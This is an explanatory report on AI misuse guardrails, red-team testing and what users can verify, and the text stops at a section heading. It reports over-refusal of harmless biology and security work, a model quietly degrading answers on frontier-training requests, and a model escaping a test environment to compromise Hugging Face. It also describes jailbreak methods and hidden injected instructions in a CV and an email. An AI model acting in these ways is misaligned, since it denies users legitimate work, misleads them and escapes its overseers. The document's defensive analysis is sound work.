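# Guardrails and red-team tests against misuse of deployed AI systems, and what users can verify

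## Who misuses AI systems, who guards against it, and who can check

Guardrails are measures around or inside an AI model that prevent, limit or detect its misuse. Companies put them on publicly available chatbots, coding assistants, image generators and agents, which are programs that let a model act by itself, for example by browsing the web or sending email. Red-team tests are organised attacks on these systems to find and measure their weak points before criminals do. The need for both has grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a steep rise in misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. It also reports that some models now outscore PhD-level experts on certain biological and chemical benchmarks, and that attackers can consistently get round these models' safeguards.

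Users can see little of these safeguards. A provider's website may promise a content filter, but users cannot see the servers where it would run. The largest companies' promises have the same problem. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they will handle the risks of their most capable models. The *Second key update* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes these commitments as hard for outsiders to verify.

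### Direct and indirect misuse

Direct misuse happens when a user gets an AI system to help with something harmful. For example, a fraudster asks a chatbot for a message that will trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords, and the chatbot writes it.

In indirect misuse, someone other than the user steers the system through material it reads or learned from in training. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate, who has no access to the model, has hidden text in a CV instructing it to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Attackers can also tamper with training material, though this is slower. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that publishers of training datasets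 sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace the content.

The user is the adversary in direct misuse, which mostly harms people who may never use the system. Indirect misuse often makes the user the victim, as the recruiter is, and so gives the user a personal stake in knowing whether the defences work.

Authors define "misuse" differently, so their counts of it are rarely comparable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the EU's AI Act in treating use outside the provider's intended purpose as misuse, whether by a deploying company, a user or a third party. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) includes accidental as well as malicious misuse. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classes jailbreaks,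 hidden instructions, deepfakes and employees' unapproved use of AI tools as misuse. NIST's category is narrower and covers deliberate attempts to get around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A deepfake from an image generator with no restrictions would fall outside NIST's category, though it could well count as misuse by the AI Act's standard.

### The parties

Several firms may help provide a single chatbot. For example, a model developer might train a model and sell access to an education company, which uses it to build a homework helper for schoolchildren. The education company writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), connects the model to a web search, and puts its own name on the product. The family that pays for the product sees the education company as its provider.

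That company may also rent its content filter from a guardrail supplier. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared such products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and their own employer, Enkrypt AI. The user is the child at the keyboard. An outsider is anyone who can place text where the chatbot will read it, such as the owner of a web page that the search brings up. An auditor is an independent party who examines the system, or the company behind it, and reports whether the company's claims are true.

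Each of these parties sees only part of the system. The education company cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer does not know which web pages the homework helper will read. Casper and Mindermann's report finds that responsibility for agents is likewise divided among developers, deploying companies, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can secure an agent alone. This division also complicates checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

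### Guardrails and the attacks on them

In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a checkpoint between user and model. The 2024 survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* describes systems that compare each answer with preset rules, then show it, block it or replace it with a warning. In the wider sense, guardrails also include changes to the model itself and the handling of accounts. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, Clifford lists training a model further to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, removing harmful material from training data, and monitoring. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Developers combine such safeguards so that if one fails, others may still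 prevent misuse. Most of them work only while the model stays on the provider's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run it without the filters. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models for under $200.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads users' requests and the chatbot's answers, and flags those that fall under a banned category. Anyone can download Meta's classifier, Llama Guard 3. Because the classifier is separate from the chatbot, a trick that works on the chatbot may still fail on the classifier. But attackers can target classifiers too, and NIST warns that a classifier and the model it monitors may fail on the same inputs.

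A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. NIST sorts hand-made jailbreaks by the weakness they target. Some exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by assigning it a character who never refuses. Others put the request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker than one that works once. According to Clifford, GPT-4 was jailbroken within 24 hours of its release, after six months of safety work.

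The usual technique of indirect misuse is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email, file or tool result and the model follows them. (NIST also applies the term to some instructions that users type themselves.) Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which commands typed into a web form reach the database behind it. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Current language models have no such boundary, so he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for these attacks during 2025, but sophisticated attackers still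 got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The damage depends on what the hijacked system can do, and ranges from a homework helper giving a wrong answer to an email assistant forwarding private messages to a stranger.

A red team is a group of people or programs asked to attack a system to find and measure its weaknesses. According to Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety*, the name comes from US military planning exercises in which the "red team" was the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted it. In *An Example Safety Case*, contractors, employees or outside users receive a set of harmful requests and try to get the guarded system to fulfil them, with at least the means of a novice attacker. Programs can do part of the work, with one model writing attacks and another judging whether they succeeded. The practice is still young,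 and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, found many open questions about how to run such an exercise. Even if a red team finds no weaknesses, real attackers might, because they may have more time, money or luck than the testers.

A guardrail can block a harmless request (a false positive), such as a pupil's question about how armies used poison gas in the First World War, or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Tightening a filter to reduce false negatives tends to produce more false positives. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They give the example of a ban on all text about violence, which also stops people from writing or analysing fiction that contains it. They accept blunt measures where the possible harm is severe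 enough.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The classifier caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. Their figures imply that nearly a quarter of the examples were unsafe, a much larger share than most providers of public services would expect. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, then at the same error rates the filter would stop 540 harmful requests in a million, miss 460, and wrongly block about 110,000 safe ones. Few providers could run a public service that way, so a filter's catch rate means little without its false-positive rate.

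### Who can check

The question of what users can verify originated in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), which observed that AI companies had published many ethical principles but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Its opening example was a user who has sensitive documents to translate and wants to verify the privacy promises of a translation system's maker. Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. An investigator with access could find the claim "We follow the data protocols we have specified" to be false, whereas "We will act in society's interests" is too vague to test. OpenAI's summary of the report lists ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, including third-party audits, red-team exercises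 and secure hardware. The researchers conceded that some important claims can't be verified. They wanted people to trust claims in proportion to the evidence rather than accept or reject them blindly.

Applied to guardrails, the idea yields three classes of protection:

- A *user-verifiable measure* is one whose presence or effect users can check without relying on the provider's word.
- A *trusted-party measure* is one that users cannot check, but that someone they have reason to trust has checked, with enough access to do so.
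- An *unverifiable third-party measure* is one that someone else runs and that neither the user nor anyone the user has reason to trust has checked.

The homework helper's content filter could belong to any of these categories. If the only evidence for it is a sentence on the company's website, it is an unverifiable third-party measure, however good it may be. A brochure from the guardrail supplier doesn't change that, because the supplier has a product to sell.

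Suppose the company gives an independent laboratory the filter's settings and server logs, lets it run its own attacks, and allows it to publish what it finds. The filter then becomes a trusted-party measure for parents who have reason to trust the laboratory. The laboratory's access matters as much as its reputation. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2026 auditing paper, argue that public information rarely gives enough detail for meaningful assurance, and that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of that detail confidential. They also note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its software.

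In a last variant, the company runs an open-source filter on hardware that issues an attestation (a signed statement of which program ran) with each answer. Parents, or more realistically an app on their phones, can check the signature, so the filter's operation is user-verifiable. The filter's class depends on who holds the evidence, so its code could be identical in all these cases.

"Protected by a content filter" can mean that a guardrail exists, that it ran on a given answer, or that it works. Each of these needs its own evidence, so one may be verifiable when another is not.

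| Claim | Evidence a user could hold | Evidence a trusted auditor could hold |
|---|---|---|
| The filter exists | Published source code | Code, settings and the supplier's contract |
| It ran on this answer | An attestation tied to the answer | Server logs covering the answer |
| It works | Results of the user's own test requests | Results of long, informed attacks, with error rates in both directions |

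A company may have a filter but not run it on every conversation. It might switch the filter off at busy hours to save money, or apply it only to conversations in English. Jin and colleagues designed their system to guard against careless or dishonest developers who skip the advertised guardrail or run an altered version of it.

A filter that runs doesn't necessarily work. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 ran on every example but missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source guardrail and write a jailbreak to get past it. Jin and colleagues describe a hypothetical financial news agent that gives deliberately misleading advice along with a valid proof that its guardrail ran. They warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

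Evidence that a protection works may not show which safeguard is responsible. If a parent types in ten dangerous requests and the homework helper refuses them all, the refusals may come from the advertised filter or from the model's own safety training, and the parent cannot tell which. Refusals that came from training can disappear when the company changes models. Ten refusals are also weak evidence that the helper would stop a determined attacker, who will keep rewording a request until something gets through. How well a filter works is a matter of degree, unlike whether it exists or ran, and any measurement holds only for the attacks that someone has tried.

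## Building layers against users who ask for harmful help

Developers use several layers of guardrails against direct misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers control over who gets access to a model and tests before its release, as well as the training, filtering and monitoring already described. Developers first have to decide which harms to guard against.

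### Choosing the harms

The most expensive guardrails cover a few subjects where a model's help could lead to mass casualties or widespread damage, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Fable's answers).

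OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures its models against the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

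Developers care most about uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports company assessments showing that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. But the same knowledge is used in medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A ban on the whole subject would shut out the researchers with the most use for the model, though it would be easy to enforce.

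### Writing the policy as categories

A filter needs rules precise enough to sort individual requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
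| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, though a large fraction still gets blocked |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; a block is probably a mistake |

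Answering prohibited requests would help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, to test their own systems, but Anthropic still bans these techniques because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

High-risk dual use is harder to police because the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same sentence. They differ in who they are and whose permission they have, and a classifier that reads only text cannot establish either.

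Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find and fix vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but wants to stop it from finding those that they cannot. As competing models improve, some blocked requests should therefore become allowed, even if Fable itself never changes.

*Navigating Dual-Use*, published by the security company Irregular in 2024, suggests further criteria. One is how much expertise a technique requires, since undergraduate material is easy to find elsewhere, while the few people who need expert material mostly work for known organisations that can vouch for them. Another is how long a flaw has been public. A provider might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw published yesterday but agree to write one for an old flaw that most systems have already patched.

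### Training the model to refuse

The model itself can be the first barrier. OpenAI measures its models' trained refusals with the production classifiers switched off, so the score reflects the model alone. According to OpenAI figures reported by the technology site Notebookcheck, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in known jailbreak attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Comparisons like this can overstate the newer model's improvement when the attack prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, as OpenAI says of the fixed set in its system card.

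A refusal rate of 91.5% also protects less than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI runs a harsher test in which an automated attacker converses with the model, adjusts its approach after each answer, and gets a fixed number of attempts. The model passes only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers unlike those used in its training.

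OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits to users it believes are under 18.

Trained refusals don't automatically carry over to the next version of a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that OpenAI adjusted the new model's refusal boundaries after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks regress.

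### Why separate input and output classifiers failed

Developers then add safety classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules that separates allowed from forbidden content. Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial training examples for the classifiers. In the 2025 system, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the model's answer as it appeared, without seeing the request. Together they added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made the system hard to use in a commercial product.

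*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes two kinds of attack that got past the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments, scatters them through something ordinary, such as computer code, and asks the model to put them together. The input classifier never receives the request in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals the names of food flavourings. The output classifier checks only the answer, which looks like harmless text about flavourings because the key to the disguise is in the request.

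Such tricks have a drawback for the attacker, because a model performs worse when it also has to handle fragments and ciphers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two attacks suggested to them that someone could find a third that reduced the model's abilities less.

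### The exchange classifier

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It first assesses the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks the answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) against the whole conversation, and it can stop the answer partway. This often exposes a fragmented request, because the model starts to reassemble the pieces in its answer. It can also help when the answer uses code words. A text about flavourings may look harmless alone, but the classifier also sees the instruction that explains what the flavourings stand for.

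The researchers used the existing request classifier, a modified version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to read both requests and responses, which didn't require a new kind of training. This single classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers up to $25,000–35,000, depending on the campaign, for a jailbreak that worked on eight CBRN questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

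The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the jailbreaks against the old design worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap screen before the expensive check

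Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a powerful classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues next tried a two-stage cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screened every exchange and flagged about a tenth of them as suspicious. The main classifier, now built from Claude Haiku 4.5, checked only the flagged exchanges and decided which to refuse. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because each one led to a second check rather than a refusal.

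This and more efficient software cut the exchange classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remainder because it had to read everything, so further reductions had to come from a screen that used less compute.

### The linear probe

The screen that needs the least computation reuses work the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get one score per token. The higher the score, the more the exchange resembles harmful ones. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's open model Gemma 3, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier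 needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

If a probe scored each token separately, a single odd word could stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore trained it on the average score over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the average is −1.4, well on the harmless side. It takes a sustained run of high scores to move the average to the harmful side. In live use, they switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

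They also had to change how the probe learns from its mistakes. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer while it is still being written. Two exchanges could begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then one could continue with a recipe for a weapon and the other with a recipe for soup. Ordinary training would push the probe towards rating the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful, because half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful".

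The solution was to weight the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise:

loss = Σ wₜ × Lₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at token t, and Lₜ is the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from the exchange's label. The weights wₜ add up to 1, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. A token with a smoothed score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even in an exchange that later turns harmful. But in a harmless exchange, a confident "harmful" score gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. This weighting suits a system in which one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

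On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team exercises, the probe outperformed the small external classifier from the cascade and nearly matched the larger one. It did best when it used every layer of the model, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded in that setup. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

The probe and the larger external classifier worked better together than either did alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two external classifiers. A plausible reason is that the model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer, and the probe reads the model's internal state during that process, while an external classifier has only the text.

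### The production system and its results

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 watches every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score thus still counts after it has triggered a flag, but the classifier's score can outweigh it. If the cut-off were zero, for example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer would continue.

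Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score exchanges without affecting what users see. They compared it with the earlier designs on cost, refusals and resistance to attack:

| System | Cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
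| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

The best-supported result is that the system costs less than a twentieth as much as the old pair, which makes it practical to check every exchange. The drop in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. That comparison sets the new system's 0.05% against the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

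The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the rate found for the two older systems, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward. These changes make the results less comparable, and some of them probably made attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

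In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, no participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the production system. The two-stage cascade had passed the same test, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

The researchers also learned that software bugs can defeat safeguards as effectively as jailbreaks can. Even a perfect classifier blocks nothing if a configuration error keeps the conversation from reaching it.

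### When layers fail together

How much an extra layer helps depends partly on how developers connect it and how often it misses the same attacks as the existing layers. Suppose a model's refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and either can stop a request by itself, so an attack must get past both. If their errors are independent, the classifier misses 10% of the attacks that get past the model, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If it misses half of them, 5% succeed. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% succeed and the classifier adds no protection.

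In a simple cascade, adding a stage lets more attacks through, because the system refuses only what both stages flag. If the screen catches 90% of attacks and the main classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 81% and the other 19% succeed. A cascade saves money, but its designers have to set the screen to err heavily toward flagging. Cunningham and colleagues did this by choosing a threshold at which the screen flagged the vast majority of their red-team examples.

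Assuming that the layers fail independently is risky, because an attacker can keep rewording a request to find a version that gets past all of them. The lower overlap between the probe's errors and the external classifier's is a reason to combine them, but the researchers measured it on a fixed set of old attacks, none of them written to fool that combination.

A strong layer can also hide a weak one. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of the model with different safeguards enabled. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time, so a customer could not have told from the refusals which layer was responsible. OpenAI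 fixed the problem after SecureBio reported it, and the updated version refused every request on the benchmark even without the classifiers.

OpenAI's classifiers also work in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2025 system cards, describe a fast filter that detects whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute to examine the conversations that do. Anthropic's probe instead screens for harmful exchanges from the start. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, but a topic filter also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second classifier.

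With Astra, OpenAI added monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools. This layer monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, so it mainly addresses a problem other than deliberate misuse by users.

### What follows a flag

A provider can do more with a suspicious request than allow or refuse it. Irregular lists five responses: allow it, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after some verification, refuse it and monitor the user, or refuse it. Anthropic added another with Fable 5, in which a weaker model answers when a classifier flags a request. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By August, biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

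With this fallback, a student whose harmless question trips the classifier still gets an answer, though a less capable one, so Anthropic can set the classifier more strictly. But the method is only as safe as the weaker model, and each time Anthropic switches to a stronger fallback model, it has to reassess how much that model could help an attacker.

The user also needs to know that a switch has happened. In a launch post quoted by Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to notify users of switches for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. But when people asked for help training frontier language models, the company at first lowered the quality of Fable's answers without telling them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that does this "categorically misaligned", and others objected that it made Anthropic's releases hard to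 trust. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company quickly gave in and replaced the hidden degradation with an open switch to Opus 4.8. Users can tell that a guardrail has acted when they get a refusal or a notice, but they can't easily distinguish a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake.

When the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra flag an action in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user has to review it before the work continues, Notebookcheck reports. In programs that connect to Astra directly, the task stops instead. Asking the user makes sense when the model may have overstepped its instructions, but it wouldn't stop a user who wanted the harm.

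Logging and bans work across many exchanges, so they can make a mediocre detector useful. Suppose a weapons project needs 50 harmful exchanges and a monitor has only a 10% chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance of completing all 50 unnoticed is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. A ban after the first catch would therefore stop nearly all such projects. In practice the protection is weaker, because a disguise that hides one request will often hide the next, and a banned user may open another account. Logging and bans also do little against harms that take only one or two good answers.

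### Setting the threshold

Classifiers produce scores, and someone has to decide which score is high enough to block. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Using the same rate let them compare how many attacks each classifier caught.

Anthropic was much more cautious with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, in which classifiers deliberately block some requests that the company believes are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin catches more harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. It can also limit what a jailbreak achieves, because one that shifts a classifier's judgement slightly may unblock only harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model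 so that it could release Fable's other abilities widely, knowing that this would frustrate users. After a jailbreak report led to the model's suspension in June, the company added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

The rarity of misuse matters here as it did for Llama Guard 3. In a million exchanges, the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe would send 55,000 (5.5%) to the external classifier and refuse 500 (0.05%). If one exchange in the million is harmful, at least 499 of the refusals are false positives, even though the system correctly lets through more than 99.9% of harmless traffic. If 100 are harmful and the system catches them all, 400 of the refusals are still mistakes. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the user meant harm, and a provider that banned people after a single refusal would mostly ban innocent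 users.

The average also does not show which users are refused most often. Suppose that biologists and chemists account for 1% of the traffic and receive all 500 refusals. They would see 500 refusals in 10,000 exchanges, or one in 20, while everyone else saw none. The 0.05% average would still be accurate, but a chemist would learn almost nothing from it about how often to expect a refusal.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. Understanding AI's reporter gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of the filters' strictness. On 7 August 2026 the company announced a revised classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. It had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised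 rules. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Most of the launch fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic later decided Fable could answer. If the company's tests are right, the improvement came from a more precise policy and a better-trained classifier, not just from accepting more misses to reduce false positives. However, Anthropic gives no percentage for misses and says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

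### Verified access for professionals

Some requests are dangerous from a stranger but routine from a professional. Even a good classifier can't resolve this, so developers check who is asking. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can apply for exemptions, and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

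OpenAI has taken a similar approach. At launch, the public version of Astra handled defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI reserved its most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to a wider group of defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a life sciences model.

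Verification supplies context that a text classifier lacks, but applicants give up privacy and time, and small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to prove their standing than a large company does. It also makes verified accounts a target for theft, since a criminal who takes one over may not need a jailbreak. The provider therefore still has to monitor the people it has approved.

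### The complaint from defenders

Many of the people guardrails interrupt are trying to prevent attacks. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, but lost time. Bianco points out that most organisations don't have the expertise to make such a switch during an emergency.

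He also argues that the restrictions slow defenders more than attackers, who can avoid refusals by running downloadable models with fewer restrictions or by stripping out a model's safety training. In his view, the restrictions were once worth tolerating because restricted models reasoned better than open ones, but open models have since closed most of that gap.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, ./techtipsy, gives a smaller example. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was responsible for. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer didn't want to apply to the Cyber Verification Program to get past the block, because that meant waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up any exemption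 from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used an open model, GLM 5.3, which demonstrated the flaw and helped to fix it.

Anthropic defends broad blocking in biology by saying that misuse in such a field could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards cause more friction than it wants and promises to tune them. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

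The reply is strongest where the guarded model offers help that an attacker could not get elsewhere, as Anthropic says Fable 5 does in biology. It is weaker for routine security work, because Anthropic lists incident response and fixing already identified vulnerabilities as benign, so blocking either would be an error under its own rules. Better classifiers could settle much of this part of the dispute without a policy change.

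People disagree about how to handle other requests. The same engineer wanted to know whether published attack code could be adapted for use against the company's services. This is a sensible question for a defender, but it amounts to developing an exploit, which Anthropic deliberately blocks for users it hasn't verified. The block mainly inconveniences honest users if an open model can do the job equally well, but if the guarded model is much better at it, lifting the block would help attackers too. Which case applies can change with each new release of an open or guarded model.

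Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model ready. The record would show a team how often its own work is blocked, which it cannot learn from a provider's average over all traffic.

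## Building layers against instructions hidden in what the system reads

The guardrails described so far check users' requests for harm. They do little against prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless but the material the system fetches to fulfill it contains an attack.

Suppose a shop owner has an AI assistant that can read and send email. She asks it to find the invoice number in a supplier's latest message and send it to Anna, her accountant. A criminal has taken over the supplier's account and added a line to the message in white text on a white background. The line instructs the assistant to forward the owner's bank correspondence to an outside address. The owner can't see it, but the assistant reads it along with the rest of the message.

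### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

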